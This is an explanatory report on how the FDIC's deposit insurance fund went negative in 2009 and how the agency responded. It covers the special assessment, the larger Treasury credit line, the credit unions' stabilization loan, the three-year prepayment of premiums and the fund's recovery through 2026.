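About $28.7 billion of the provisions was for banks that were still open. The other $11.2 billion covered losses on the year's 95 failures beyond what the FDIC had reserved at the end of 2008. The fund's balance was therefore negative because of failures the FDIC expected but had not yet paid for. On the same day, the fund held $23.4 billion in cash and Treasury securities, including $8.7 billion just collected in regular and special assessments.

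### Why $5.5 billion was too little

The FDIC had based the special assessment on a loss forecast that soon became outdated. The table shows the FDIC's estimates of what bank failures would cost the fund from 2009 to 2013.

| Forecast made in 2009 | Expected losses, 2009 to 2013 | Special assessment |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | $65 billion | $15 billion proposed |
| May | $70 billion | $5.5 billion adopted |
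| September | $100 billion | $5.5 billion collected |

Between February and May, the FDIC raised its forecast by $5 billion and reduced the charge by almost twice that amount. The forecast rose by another $30 billion over the next four months. Murton (2009), in *Special Assessment, Restoration Plan and Proposal for Maintaining Fund Liquidity*, attributed the increase to the worsening condition of banks. The FDIC's list of problem institutions had grown from 305 to 416 in the second quarter alone, and the share of loans that were seriously overdue was the highest in 26 years of data.

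Staff expected most of the losses in the five-year forecast to come in 2009 and 2010, so the FDIC recorded much of the deterioration quickly, even though it does not book a five-year forecast all at once. In the third quarter alone, provisions for losses were $21.7 billion, about four times the special assessment. The September forecast of $100 billion eventually proved too high, but the fund's balance in 2009 depended on what the FDIC expected at the time.

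Keeping the original charge would have delayed the fund's fall below zero but not prevented it. Another $9.5 billion would have left the fund with a balance of about $1.3 billion at the end of September and about minus $11.4 billion at the end of December, when the actual balance was minus $20.9 billion. These figures assume that the larger charge caused no additional bank failures.

The FDIC knew in May that its projections were uncertain, so it kept the power to repeat the special assessment. But two more assessments would have raised only about $11 billion, and in September it decided not to impose them. In its history of the crisis, the FDIC acknowledged that the special assessment had failed to keep the fund's balance positive.

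To end the year with the fund at zero, the FDIC would have needed a special assessment of about $26.4 billion, or 35 basis points of the regular assessment base. Banks earned a combined $1.8 billion in the first half of 2009, after the actual special assessment of $5.5 billion. Charging them $26.4 billion instead would have turned that profit into a loss of roughly $19 billion before any tax savings.

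## May 2009: Congress enlarges the FDIC's right to borrow from the Treasury

On May 20, 2009, Congress raised the limit on the FDIC's direct loans from the Treasury from $30 billion to $100 billion. The FDIC did not borrow any of this money, even while the fund's balance was negative. The larger limit still affected how much banks paid that year and how much the fund could legally owe.

### Two ways to borrow

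The FDIC can borrow directly from the Treasury or from the Federal Financing Bank, a lender within the Treasury. The *Borrowing authority* section of the U.S. Code sets different terms for each.

| | Direct Treasury loan | Federal Financing Bank loan |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | $100 billion outstanding at any time | No dollar limit of its own, but a ceiling on the fund's total obligations applies |
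| Approval | Treasury secretary | Federal Financing Bank |
| Interest | At least a rate the secretary sets, based on market yields on government debt of similar maturity | Set by the Federal Financing Bank |
| Repayment | On a schedule agreed with the Treasury, out of banks' assessments | Set by the Federal Financing Bank |

Before the Treasury can release any money, it must sign a repayment agreement with the FDIC. The agreement must show that assessment income will cover principal and interest. The two agencies must also consult the banking committees of the House and Senate about the repayment schedule.

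This condition would have mattered for a large loan. If the FDIC had borrowed the full $100 billion at 3 percent and repaid it in equal installments over ten years, banks would have had to pay $11.7 billion a year. That would have used up nearly all of the regular premiums, which were bringing in about $12 billion a year in 2009.

The ceiling on the fund's total obligations comes from a neighboring section of the U.S. Code:

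**maximum obligations = cash + 90% of the fair value of other assets + Treasury borrowing limit**

At the end of 2008 the ceiling was $69.0 billion, according to GAO. The FDIC had an agreement to borrow up to $100 billion from the Federal Financing Bank, but the formula kept it from using the full amount. The Treasury limit counts in the formula whether or not the FDIC has borrowed anything, so raising that limit allows the fund to owe more to any lender. With a Treasury limit of $100 billion instead of $30 billion, the ceiling at the end of 2008 would have been $139.0 billion.

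The formula became more important once the fund's balance fell below zero, because a fund with more liabilities than assets can stay under the ceiling only if the sum includes the Treasury limit. At the end of September 2009 the balance was minus $8.2 billion. If the contingent loss reserve counts as an obligation, as the law's wording on contingent liabilities suggests, the old $30 billion limit would have left less than $22 billion of room for new debts, and the new limit added $70 billion to that room.

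### The loans of 1991 to 1993

The FDIC had borrowed from the government once before, during the bank and thrift crisis of the early 1990s. In November 1990, Congress allowed the FDIC to borrow from the Federal Financing Bank, and the FDIC signed a loan agreement the following January. According to the FDIC's history, it took out the first loan on June 30, 1991. The debt peaked at $15 billion on June 15, 1992, and the FDIC had repaid all of it by August 6, 1993.

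The FDIC borrowed this money as working capital, to pay for bank failures until it could sell the failed banks' assets. Proceeds from those sales can repay much of such a loan, leaving banks to cover the fund's losses and the interest.

During that crisis, Congress also raised the limit on the FDIC's direct borrowing from the Treasury, from $3 billion to $5 billion in 1989 and then to $30 billion in December 1991. The 1991 law also required a repayment schedule covered by assessments.

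### The request for a larger line

The $30 billion limit had not changed for more than 17 years. On February 3, 2009, the FDIC asked Congress to raise it to $100 billion, according to Getter and Gonzales (2009), in *The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC)*. The day before, Federal Reserve Chair Ben Bernanke had written to Christopher Dodd, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, in support of a larger line of credit. Bernanke wrote that it would help the FDIC "respond expeditiously to emergency situations", according to National Mortgage Professional's *The crux and craze of loan modification* (2009). Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner also backed the change, according to NBC Philadelphia's *FDIC Wants Bail out Too*.

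The FDIC based its request on the growth of the banking industry. Murton told senators in March that banks' assets had risen from $4.5 trillion in 1991 to almost $14 trillion. Raising the $30 billion limit in proportion would bring it to about $93 billion, close to the amount the agency wanted.

Dodd's bill, *The Depositor Protection Act of 2009* (U.S. Senate, 2009), had sponsors from both parties. It would also let the FDIC borrow up to $500 billion until the end of 2010 if the Federal Reserve and the Treasury agreed. Murton called this contingency planning and said the FDIC should be able to show it had access to cash even under high stress.

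Fortune's *Washington plans for big bank failure* (2009) took the $500 billion figure as a sign that officials were preparing for the collapse of a large bank. In the Wall Street Journal, Paletta's *FDIC Bill Dodges a New TARP Fight* (2009) pointed out that the bill could give the Obama administration more money for the financial system without another debate over the unpopular $700 billion bank rescue, known as TARP. The final law limited that possibility by barring the FDIC from using the temporary authority to fund its obligations under TARP programs that bought or guaranteed assets.

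### The debate in Congress

The larger credit line had broad support, but lawmakers disagreed about which bill should contain it. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, wanted a separate vote on Dodd's bill. A statement from his office, *The bipartisan Dodd-Crapo bill should not be held hostage*, objected to combining it with more controversial legislation. Congress instead put the credit line into the Helping Families Save Their Homes Act, which dealt mainly with mortgages and foreclosures.

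The most disputed proposal in that package would have let bankruptcy judges reduce the mortgage debt on a person's main home. The House had approved it, but the Senate rejected it and then passed the rest of the bill 91 to 5. When the House took up the Senate's version on May 19, members mostly debated foreclosure relief (Congressional Record, 2009).

Members who discussed the credit line presented it as help for small banks. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, argued that without it the FDIC would have to charge banks more to keep money in reserve. Lynn Jenkins, a Republican from Kansas, said community banks in her district had not caused the crisis and should not pay for other institutions' mistakes. The American Bankers Association and the Independent Community Bankers of America urged the House to pass the bill, mainly because the FDIC had promised a smaller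 special assessment in return.

The Act made the $100 billion limit permanent. Going above it required several approvals:

1. Two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board had to recommend the increase in writing.
2. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, had to decide that the FDIC needed the money.
3. The FDIC then had to explain the increase to the banking committees in Congress.

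The FDIC probably could not have borrowed $500 billion and also met the repayment condition. Repaying a loan of that size over 30 years at 3 percent interest would cost $25.5 billion a year, about twice what regular premiums were bringing in.

The Act also gave the FDIC up to eight years, instead of five, to restore the reserve ratio, and kept the $250,000 insurance limit in place through 2013.

The permanent limit is still $100 billion. That amount equaled about 2.1 percent of insured deposits at the end of 2008, but 0.9 percent by June 2025, when insured deposits had grown to about $10.7 trillion.

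### What a loan does to the fund's accounts

The example below follows a hypothetical $20 billion Treasury loan through the fund's accounts, starting from the actual figures at the end of 2008. Amounts are in billions of dollars and exclude interest.

| | Liquid assets | Other assets | Treasury loan | Other liabilities | Fund balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2008 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 0 | 32.7 | 17.3 |
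| The FDIC borrows $20 billion | 48.9 | 21.1 | 20.0 | 32.7 | 17.3 |
| Banks fail and the fund pays out $20 billion | 28.9 | 36.1 | 20.0 | 27.7 | 17.3 |
| The fund recovers $15 billion and repays that much | 28.9 | 21.1 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 17.3 |
| Banks pay $5 billion in assessments, which repays the rest | 28.9 | 21.1 | 0 | 27.7 | 22.3 |

The $20 billion loan adds equal amounts of cash and debt, so the fund's balance stays the same. The fund then spends the money on failed banks and receives claims worth $15 billion. The contingent loss reserve already covered the other $5 billion. Selling the failed banks' assets brings in enough to repay three quarters of the loan.

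The balance rises only in the last step, when banks pay assessments. They would have owed those assessments for the fund's losses even if the FDIC had never borrowed. Interest would reduce the balance slightly, by $400 million at a 2 percent rate for each year that the whole loan was outstanding.

### Why the FDIC did not borrow

The FDIC kept its policy of reserving the credit line for unforeseen losses. In an April 2009 speech, Bair said that the old $30 billion line left only a "thin margin of error" for such losses.

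The law allows the FDIC to borrow whatever its board considers necessary for insurance purposes, within the limits and the repayment rules, whether the losses are unforeseen or projected. The distinction was also hard to apply because the forecasts changed so quickly. By September 2009, the FDIC had added $35 billion to its loss forecast that it had not foreseen in February. The policy could have justified a loan to cover that amount because it was unforeseen, but once the new forecast existed, the losses were projected and banks were supposed to pay for them.

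Some lawmakers wanted the FDIC to use the line. Senator Carl Levin urged Bair to borrow from the Treasury instead of raising fees on all banks, according to HousingWire's *FDIC May Borrow from Treasury*. Levin argued that another large fee would take capital from community banks that had mostly avoided the worst lending practices, leaving them with less to lend.

The economic case for Levin's proposal was reasonable. Banks would have had to repay the loan, but they could have done so after the recession, when their profits had recovered. The interest would have been modest, at $600 million for a three-year loan of $10 billion at 2 percent. The FDIC had also borrowed a large sum in the early 1990s and repaid it quickly.

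The FDIC feared that a Treasury loan might start a public debate, and it wanted to keep the fund directly financed by banks. Banks would eventually have had to pay the interest on a loan through higher assessments. In late 2009 the agency instead raised cash by collecting three years of regular premiums in advance, without paying interest.

### The credit unions' loan

The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) manages a separate insurance fund for credit unions. Credit unions faced a similar problem in 2009, and the same Act gave them a different solution.

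The trouble began at corporate credit unions, which handle payments and investments for ordinary credit unions. Several had bought top-rated mortgage-backed securities that later lost much of their value. On March 20, 2009, the NCUA took control of the two at the center of the problem, U.S. Central and Western Corporate. The National Association of Federal Credit Unions, a trade group, put the resulting losses to the insurance fund at about $5.9 billion.

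Ordinary credit unions had to cover these losses almost immediately. Each one keeps a deposit in the insurance fund equal to 1 percent of its insured accounts and must top it up when the fund loses money. The trade group warned that this would leave more than two thirds of credit unions with a loss for 2009.

The Act created a separate Temporary Corporate Credit Union Stabilization Fund to take over the costs. It also raised the NCUA's Treasury credit line from $100 million to $6 billion, with a temporary option to borrow up to $30 billion. Unlike the FDIC, the NCUA used its line.

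The stabilization fund had seven years from its first loan to repay the Treasury, unless the Treasury agreed to an extension. The interest rate was the market yield on government debt with a year left to maturity, reset annually. Before each repayment, the NCUA had to check whether the fund had enough money. If it might fall short, every federally insured credit union had to pay a special premium, set at the same percentage of insured accounts for all of them. Repaying $5.9 billion in equal amounts over seven years would take about $840 million a year before interest.

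The loan did not improve the credit unions' net worth, for the same reason that borrowing would not have improved the FDIC's. The relief came from moving the losses into a separate fund that the law allowed to run a deficit. Surviving credit unions could then record their share of the cost year by year as they paid premiums, instead of all at once in 2009.

### Did the industry pay for everything?

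Murton told the Senate that the FDIC's guarantee "has always been funded by the industry". Wayne Abernathy, an executive at the American Bankers Association, made the same claim in American Banker in 2013, writing that the industry still provided all the funding for deposit insurance and that the FDIC might never use its Treasury credit line.

The claim is fair as a description of who paid the fund's losses, since the FDIC repaid its earlier loans in full and did not borrow in 2009.

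The government's guarantee had value for banks even though the FDIC never used the credit line. The clearest evidence is the $9.5 billion cut in the special assessment, which the larger line made possible. The cut was a significant benefit for most banks in a year of very low profits.

Much of that $9.5 billion was only postponed, since banks still had to rebuild the fund later. The lasting benefit was that the FDIC could borrow in an emergency without paying a fee to keep the credit line available. The law requires interest only on the money it borrows. Private lenders usually charge companies a fee for keeping a line open. At an illustrative rate of 0.25 percent, a $100 billion line would cost $250 million a year.

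The government also carries the risk that surviving banks could not pay. In a severe enough crisis, the FDIC might be unable to borrow from the Treasury because it could not show that future assessments would cover the loan. Depositors would then have to rely on the federal government's broader promise, for which banks also do not pay the Treasury. Murton told senators that insured deposits had the "full faith and credit of the United States" behind them.

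It is harder to establish how much the government's backing helped keep depositors calm. The fund's balance was negative for seven quarters, from September 2009 to March 2011. Abernathy wrote that depositors showed no crisis of confidence in 2009 or 2010, and that no crowds gathered outside closed banks as they had in the 1930s. Abernathy, who represented the banking industry, saw this as a success for funding the system without the Treasury.

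The same facts also support the opposite view, that depositors trusted the government to protect them whatever the fund's balance. If they had been relying on the fund's own money, a balance below zero should have worried them, but they stayed calm. They also had the higher insurance limit, and a temporary FDIC program guaranteed business checking and other non-interest-bearing accounts without limit. That program covered up to $680 billion at the end of 2008.

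The fund also never ran out of cash, even while its balance was negative. Depositors' behavior therefore can't show whether they would have stayed calm if the FDIC had needed a Treasury loan to pay them.

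## September to December 2009: banks prepay three years of assessments

In a memo to the board on September 28, 2009, Murton forecast that from the first quarter of 2010 the FDIC would need more money for failing banks than it had in liquid assets, and that the shortage could be large through 2010 and 2011. The board responded by requiring banks to prepay their regular premiums through the end of 2012. On December 30 the FDIC collected $45.7 billion this way, more than eight times what the special assessment had raised.

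### The cash forecast

In June 2008 the fund had about $55 billion in assets, almost all of it in cash and Treasury securities. A year later it had nearly $65 billion, but only about $22 billion of that was liquid. Much of the rest consisted of claims on failed banks.

In August the FDIC had put the fund's total reserves at $42.4 billion, the sum of its $10.4 billion balance and its $32.0 billion contingent loss reserve. The fund could absorb that much in losses before its balance fell below zero, but it did not have $42.4 billion to spend.

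The FDIC's history of the crisis gives a higher figure for liquid assets in June 2009, a little under $30 billion, probably because it includes fees that the FDIC had collected for guaranteeing bank debt. App and Edwards (2009), in *Second Quarter 2009 CFO Report to the Board*, valued the fund's main portfolio at $22.0 billion and listed about $7.6 billion more in separate portfolios, nearly all of it from the debt guarantee program. The total is about $29.6 billion.

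The fund's main portfolio shrank from $22.0 billion to $16.3 billion in the three months to the end of September, according to App and Edwards, even though banks had just paid $8.7 billion in premiums. Without that payment, less than half of the $16.3 billion would have been left. The FDIC's two reported figures make the fund's cash look almost unchanged because the agency used the narrower measure in September and the wider one in November, when it reported about $23 billion for the end of September.

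The FDIC was also spending faster, paying out $9.3 billion for 24 bank failures in the second quarter and $16.5 billion for 50 in the third. Without the prepayment, the main portfolio would have held about $14 billion at the end of December, less than the FDIC had paid out for the third quarter's failures. Asset sales would still have brought in some money, but the forecast of a shortage in early 2010 looks reasonable.

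Murton's forecast already allowed for loss sharing, which reduced the need for cash. Under a loss-sharing agreement, the buyer of a failed bank takes nearly all of the bank's assets, and the FDIC promises to cover part of any later losses on them. The FDIC pays little or nothing on the day of the failure. The FDIC used these agreements for 36 of the 50 failures in the third quarter. Murton warned that the forecast depended heavily on how the FDIC handled future failures and how quickly it could sell the assets it kept.

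### Four ways to raise cash

Murton's staff compared the prepayment with three other options.

| | Cash for the fund | Fund balance | Bank earnings | Interest | Federal debt limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two more special assessments | $5.5 billion or $11 billion | Rises at once | Fall at once | None | No effect |
| Higher regular premiums | Arrives each quarter | Rises gradually | Fall gradually | None | No effect |
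| Loan from the Treasury or Federal Financing Bank | Immediate | No change | Fall later, as banks repay the loan | Banks pay it through premiums | Loan counts toward the limit |
| Prepaid premiums | About $45 billion at once | No immediate change | No immediate change | The fund pays none | Staff believed they would not count |

Two more special assessments would have raised less than the FDIC had just spent on failures in one quarter. Staff thought that adding higher regular premiums would not solve the problem either, unless rates became very high. Banks paid an average of about 16 basis points in regular premiums in 2009, according to the FDIC's annual report. Raising $45 billion more in a single year would have taken roughly another 59 basis points.

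A Treasury loan could have provided enough cash, but the FDIC wanted banks to keep financing the fund directly. Bair said in a press release (FDIC, 2009) that the industry would not turn to the "increasingly weary taxpayer."

The final rule, *Prepaid Assessments* (Federal Register, 2009), summarizes the more than 800 comments the FDIC received on its proposal, about 680 of them form letters. Most commenters preferred prepayment to another special assessment, which they considered unpredictable and harmful to earnings.

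Some commenters still wanted the FDIC to borrow from the Treasury. They argued that the public already saw banks as bailed out, so a loan would do little further damage to their reputation. They also thought this was the kind of emergency the FDIC had been saving its credit line for. Others feared that the Treasury would demand special assessments as a condition of repayment, or impose restrictions like those of the TARP rescue program on all banks. The FDIC added that a repayment schedule could limit its freedom to set premiums.

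Another suggestion was to permanently transfer the debt guarantee fees, which had so far exceeded the program's losses, to the fund. The FDIC refused because it still had guarantees outstanding and might need the money to cover them. It was willing to count the fees as cash it could use for failed banks, but not as income for the fund.

### An interest-free loan from banks

A few commenters pointed out that the prepayment amounted to an interest-free loan from banks to the FDIC, and many asked for interest or a discount. The FDIC refused, partly for a legal reason. It was collecting the premiums early under a law that requires banks to pay them at whatever times its board prescribes. A separate provision lets the FDIC borrow from banks, but only from those that agree to lend. The FDIC reasoned that paying interest would turn the prepayment into borrowing, so it could no longer require every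 bank to take part.

The cost to banks depended on what else they could have done with the money. If the $45.7 billion ran down in 13 equal quarterly steps, starting in March 2010, banks would have lent the FDIC an average of about $25 billion for three and a quarter years. Prepaying would have cost them about $200 million if the cash would otherwise have earned 0.25 percent, or about $4 billion if they could have lent it at 5 percent. A Treasury loan on the same schedule at 2 percent would have cost $1.6 billion in interest, which banks would have paid through later premiums.

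The FDIC expected prepayment to cost banks little because interest rates were so low. It estimated that banks would lose 0.03 to 0.04 percent of their total interest over the period.

A few commenters proposed a compromise in which banks could choose whether to prepay three years of premiums. The FDIC would borrow the rest from the Treasury, and only the banks that had not prepaid would pay the interest. This would have suited banks with profitable uses for their cash. But the FDIC considered voluntary prepayment equivalent to borrowing from banks, with the same uncertainty about how much it would raise, and it did not want a Treasury loan.

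### Calculating the prepayment

Each bank had to pay its estimated premiums for 13 quarters, from the last quarter of 2009 to the last quarter of 2012:

**prepayment = sum over 13 quarters of (projected assessment base × annual rate ÷ 4)**

The FDIC started with each bank's assessment base for the third quarter of 2009 and assumed it would grow 5 percent a year. It used the bank's rate on September 30, 2009, and added 3 basis points for 2011 and 2012, because the board had already decided to raise all rates by that amount.

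The table applies the formula to a bank with a starting base of $1 billion and a rate of 14 basis points.

| Period | Annual rate (basis points) | Average projected base | Premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2009 | 14 | $1.012 billion | $0.35 million |
| 2010 | 14 | $1.044 billion | $1.46 million |
| 2011 | 17 | $1.096 billion | $1.86 million |
| 2012 | 17 | $1.151 billion | $1.96 million |
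| **Total prepayment** | | | **$5.63 million** |

The rule sets an annual growth rate of 5 percent but doesn't specify how to compound it each quarter. The calculation here uses a quarterly rate that grows the base by exactly 5 percent over four quarters. Other common methods change the total by about $15,000 at most.

On December 30 the bank also owed its ordinary third-quarter premium of $350,000, which brought its total payment to almost $6 million, about 17 times its usual quarterly bill. In the FDIC letter *Prepaid Assessments* (2009), Murton told banks to make sure they had enough money available.

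Many commenters thought 5 percent growth was too high, especially for banks whose deposits had been growing slowly. The FDIC replied that the industry's domestic deposits had grown by more than 5 percent over the past one, three and five years, and that a single rate was simpler and fairer. Others objected to prepaying a rate increase that might prove unnecessary.

Without the assumed growth and rate increase, the example bank would have prepaid $4.55 million. The two assumptions together added $1.08 million, or 24 percent.

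However, they did not change how much the bank would owe. The FDIC calculated each quarter's premium from the bank's actual base and rate, then deducted it from the prepaid amount. If the bank's deposits did not grow and its rate stayed at 14 basis points, the FDIC would refund the extra $1.08 million. If examiners lowered its rating and its rate rose, the prepayment would run out early, and the bank would have to start paying in cash again.

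### How banks and the fund recorded the payment

A prepaid premium is an asset for the bank, because the bank has paid for insurance it has not yet received. For the fund, the same amount is a liability called deferred revenue. The bank records an expense, and the fund records income, only as each quarter of coverage passes.

The table follows the example bank's $5.63 million prepayment. It shows changes from the day before the payment, in millions of dollars, if the bank's actual premiums match the forecast. It leaves out taxes and FDIC spending on failed banks.

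| | Bank's cash | Bank's prepaid expense | Bank's equity | Fund's cash | Fund's deferred revenue | Fund balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 30, 2009 | −5.63 | +5.63 | 0 | +5.63 | +5.63 | 0 |
| December 31, 2009 | −5.63 | +5.28 | −0.35 | +5.63 | +5.28 | +0.35 |
| End of 2010 | −5.63 | +3.82 | −1.81 | +5.63 | +3.82 | +1.81 |
| End of 2011 | −5.63 | +1.96 | −3.67 | +5.63 | +1.96 | +3.67 |
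| End of 2012 | −5.63 | 0 | −5.63 | +5.63 | 0 | +5.63 |

On the day of the payment, the bank exchanges one asset for another and its equity stays the same. The next day it records the premium for the last quarter of 2009, which it would have owed anyway. A special assessment of $5.63 million would have immediately reduced its equity by the full amount, before any tax savings.

Capital rules generally require a bank to hold more equity against riskier assets. The FDIC believed that banks could treat the prepayment as a claim on a US government agency, with a risk weight of zero, so prepaying would not increase the capital they needed. However, banks could no longer use the money to make loans or pay depositors.

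The FDIC recorded $3.0 billion of the $45.7 billion in prepaid assessments as income to the fund for the last quarter of 2009 and the other $42.7 billion as a liability at the end of the year. The prepayment gave the FDIC plenty of cash but did not improve the fund's balance of minus $20.9 billion.

The early payment also meant that the FDIC would receive much less cash from regular premiums until 2013. In case it ran short again before then, the rule let banks use their prepayments only for regular premiums, so they would have to pay any further special assessment with new money.

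Many commenters wanted banks to be able to deduct the full prepayment from their taxable income in 2009. General tax rules usually require a business to spread the deduction for a prepaid expense over time. The FDIC replied that banks could deduct each quarter's premium at least as quickly as before, so prepaying would not make their tax treatment worse.

### Exemptions and refunds

The FDIC could exempt a bank on its own initiative if prepaying would endanger the bank. Other banks could apply for an exemption if the payment would seriously reduce their liquidity or cause hardship. Exempt banks kept paying their premiums each quarter.

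The board adopted the final rule on November 12, less than seven weeks before the prepayments were due. *Final Rule on Prepaid Assessments* (Murton and Thompson, 2009) describes several changes from the September proposal.

| | September proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of unused prepayments | December 30, 2014 | After the premium due on June 30, 2013, or sooner if the FDIC had enough cash |
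| Hardship needed for an exemption | Significant | Extraordinary |
| Partial exemption | Possible | Not available |
| Exempt bank that wants to prepay | No procedure | May ask the FDIC to withdraw the exemption |

With the earlier refund date, the FDIC addressed a complaint made by every commenter who had written about the timing. Banks that applied for exemptions now faced a stricter hardship test. Some commenters had asked for blanket exemptions, such as for new banks or all banks with less than $1 billion in assets, but the FDIC kept to individual decisions. It promised that by November 23 it would notify the banks it was exempting on its own initiative, and that by December 15 it would decide most applications.

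Exempting weak banks reduced the amount collected out of proportion to their number, because riskier banks pay higher rates. Banks that had not prepaid owed $281 million for the last quarter of 2009, almost 9 percent of all premiums for that quarter. By a rough calculation, the FDIC would have collected about $4 billion more if they had prepaid.

Banks that had prepaid could sell their prepayment to another insured bank, but they could not use it as collateral. The FDIC expected about 75 transfers in the first year. If two banks merged, the surviving bank could use what remained of the other's prepayment.

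If a bank failed, the FDIC deducted any premiums the bank already owed and returned the rest of its prepayment to the receiver, which made the money available to the bank's creditors. The fund would get part of it back through its claim on the receivership, but the prepayment did not protect the fund against losing the premiums the bank would have owed for quarters after the failure.

### Eight years to restore the fund

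The prepayment solved the cash problem, but the fund's balance would still recover slowly. On September 29, the board extended the restoration plan from seven years to eight, the general limit Congress had set in May. This gave the FDIC until the end of 2016 to bring the reserve ratio back to 1.15 percent. It planned to keep rates unchanged through 2010 and raise all of them by 3 basis points on January 1, 2011.

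| Staff projection | With the 3-basis-point increase | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fund balance above zero | 2012 | Possibly not until 2013 |
| Reserve ratio back at 1.15 percent | First quarter of 2017 | Late 2018 |

Even with the increase, the FDIC expected to miss the new deadline by one quarter. Murton told the board that forecasts so far ahead were very uncertain and that it could raise rates again if necessary.

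The increase would bring in about $2.3 billion a year on the 2009 assessment base. Staff thought banks could afford it by 2011. In earlier downturns, banks' loan losses had peaked about a year after the economy's low point, and signs in September 2009 suggested that the economy had stopped shrinking. Banks had set aside more than $300 billion for loan losses over the previous five quarters, so even a moderate improvement in their loans would free up far more money than the higher premiums would cost.

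FDIC rules let the board raise rates by 3 basis points without a new round of public comments. Adopting the increase 15 months early gave banks time to plan for it and raised the prepayment by roughly $5 billion. The commenters who called it premature were right, since the FDIC canceled the increase before it took effect.

In the spring, the FDIC had charged banks $5.5 billion because it feared that a balance near zero would worry depositors. In its September plan, it accepted that the balance might stay below zero for years, as long as it had enough cash to protect depositors. It still asked whether the plan should include a special assessment or temporarily higher rates to bring the balance above zero within a year of January 2011. A number of commenters opposed the idea, and the FDIC left it out.

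### Whether the prepayment reduced lending

The main banking trade groups, including the American Bankers Association and the Independent Community Bankers of America, supported the prepayment. The American Bankers Association told the FDIC that the plan struck the right balance between the agency's need for cash and banks' obligations to their communities. But several hundred commenters, most using form letters, complained that the deposit-based formula was unfair to small banks. They wanted the FDIC to use total assets minus Tier 1 capital, as it had for the special assessment. The FDIC answered that a prepayment of regular premiums had to use the regular assessment base and that changing that base would require a separate rule or a new law.

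Some critics argued that the prepayment would lead banks to lend less or borrow to replace the cash. A few said banks were holding extra cash because they expected depositors to withdraw money and borrowers to return once the economy recovered.

The FDIC expected most of the money to come from banks' idle cash. Banks had more than $1.3 trillion in liquid balances in June 2009, 22 percent more than a year earlier, and the prepayment was about 3.5 percent of those balances. Many banks had built up cash as a precaution after short-term lending markets froze in 2008.

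Banks still had plenty of cash after they paid. At the end of 2009, cash and balances at other institutions, including the Federal Reserve, averaged 8.0 percent of banks' assets, compared with 5.0 percent from 2003 to 2007. The prepayment equaled about 0.3 percent of the industry's assets, so it used a small part of this increase.

These averages make a large effect on total lending unlikely, but individual banks could still have had problems. The FDIC calculated that 95.8 percent of small banks, those with no more than $175 million in assets, would need less than a quarter of their cash and similar assets for the prepayment. The other 4.2 percent, about 190 banks, would need a quarter or more. Exemptions may have helped some of them, but a bank could find the payment inconvenient without meeting the extraordinary hardship test.

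Lending declined, but the timing suggests that causes other than the prepayment mattered more. Loans and leases fell from 61.8 percent of banks' assets in late 2005 to 55.6 percent in late 2009, according to the FDIC's history. The share kept falling until March 2015, more than two years after the last quarter that the prepayment covered. These figures can't show whether lending would have been slightly higher in 2010 if banks had kept the $45.7 billion they prepaid.

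The closest evidence on how premiums affect lending comes from a 2022 working paper by the FDIC's Center for Financial Research, so it is not independent of the agency. The paper examined the 7-basis-point rate increase of early 2009. Orrick's *FDIC examines effects of insurance premiums on bank lending* (2022) reports that lending growth fell by 1.6 percent in the quarter after the increase, and by 2 percent at banks with less than $100 million in assets. According to ABA Banking Journal, the researchers compared banks with credit unions, which have a separate insurance system.

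This finding supports the FDIC's decision not to impose more special assessments in late 2009. If a fairly small increase in premiums reduced lending, a charge of tens of billions of dollars would probably have reduced it much more. Reg Report's *‘Well founded’ are concerns that deposit insurance premiums depress bank lending* (2022) says the paper also found that keeping premiums steadier through good and bad times could reduce the harm to credit. The prepayment was consistent with this approach because it left rates unchanged for 2010.

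The study is less useful for judging the prepayment. The 7-basis-point increase cost a bank with a $1 billion assessment base an extra $175,000 for the quarter, reducing both its profits and its cash. The prepayment took about 32 times as much cash from the example bank but did not reduce its profits at the time. It would have done little harm if higher premiums discourage lending mainly by reducing profits and capital, but it could have had a larger effect if the loss of cash matters more.

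The comparison with credit unions may also understate how much premiums affected bank lending. Credit unions faced large insurance costs in early 2009, after the failures at U.S. Central and Western Corporate. If those costs made credit unions lend less, the difference in lending between them and banks would be smaller than the true effect of the banks' higher premiums.

No independent study appears to have isolated the prepayment's effect on lending. Such a study would be hard to design, because almost all banks paid on the same day and the exempt banks were mostly weak ones that would probably have cut lending anyway. It might be better to compare banks in similar condition whose prepayments took different shares of their cash. The FDIC's claim that prepaying was less harmful to lending than a special assessment is well supported, but the stronger claim that it did no harm remains unproven.

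## 2010 to 2026: how the fund was rebuilt and who paid

At the start of 2010, the fund held almost $60 billion in cash and Treasury securities, but its balance was minus $20.9 billion. The balance rose every quarter from then on and became positive again in the second quarter of 2011, after seven negative quarters. The table shows the reserve ratio from its low point to the summer of 2026.

| | Reserve ratio |
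|---|---|
| December 2009 | −0.39% |
| December 2010 | −0.12% |
| March 2011 | −0.02% |
| June 2011 | Above zero |
| June 2016 | Above 1.15%, the old legal minimum |
| September 2018 | Above 1.35%, the new legal minimum |
| June 2020 | Below 1.35% |
| June 2025 | 1.36% |
| June 2026 | 1.48% |

### The return to a positive balance

In 2010, 157 banks failed, the most since 1992, yet the fund's balance improved. The FDIC had already counted most of the losses in its $44.0 billion contingent loss reserve, so these failures drew down the reserve and cash but barely reduced the balance further. Most of the new premium income could therefore go toward raising the balance.

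FDIC (2011) reported a reserve ratio of −0.02 percent for March 2011, which implies a balance of about minus $1 billion, up about $20 billion in the five quarters since the end of 2009. Premiums had brought in about $3.3 billion in the last quarter of 2009. Five quarters at that pace would have added $16.4 billion, or about four fifths of the improvement. Most of the rest probably came from lower loss estimates, because the fund held few Treasury securities and interest rates were very low, so it would have earned little interest.

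Most of this premium income came out of the prepayments, so it brought the FDIC no new cash.

### What the failures cost

The 489 banks that failed from 2008 to 2013 cost the fund $72.5 billion, according to *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the crisis. The 2008 failures accounted for $18 billion to $20 billion of that. The rest, about $54 billion, is comparable to the September 2009 forecast of $100 billion, which covered only 2009 to 2013.

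| Forecast made in | Years covered | Forecast cost | Later estimate of actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | 2008 to 2013 | $40 billion | $72.5 billion |
| February and March 2009 | 2009 to 2013 | $65 billion | About $54 billion |
| May 2009 | 2009 to 2013 | $70 billion | About $54 billion |
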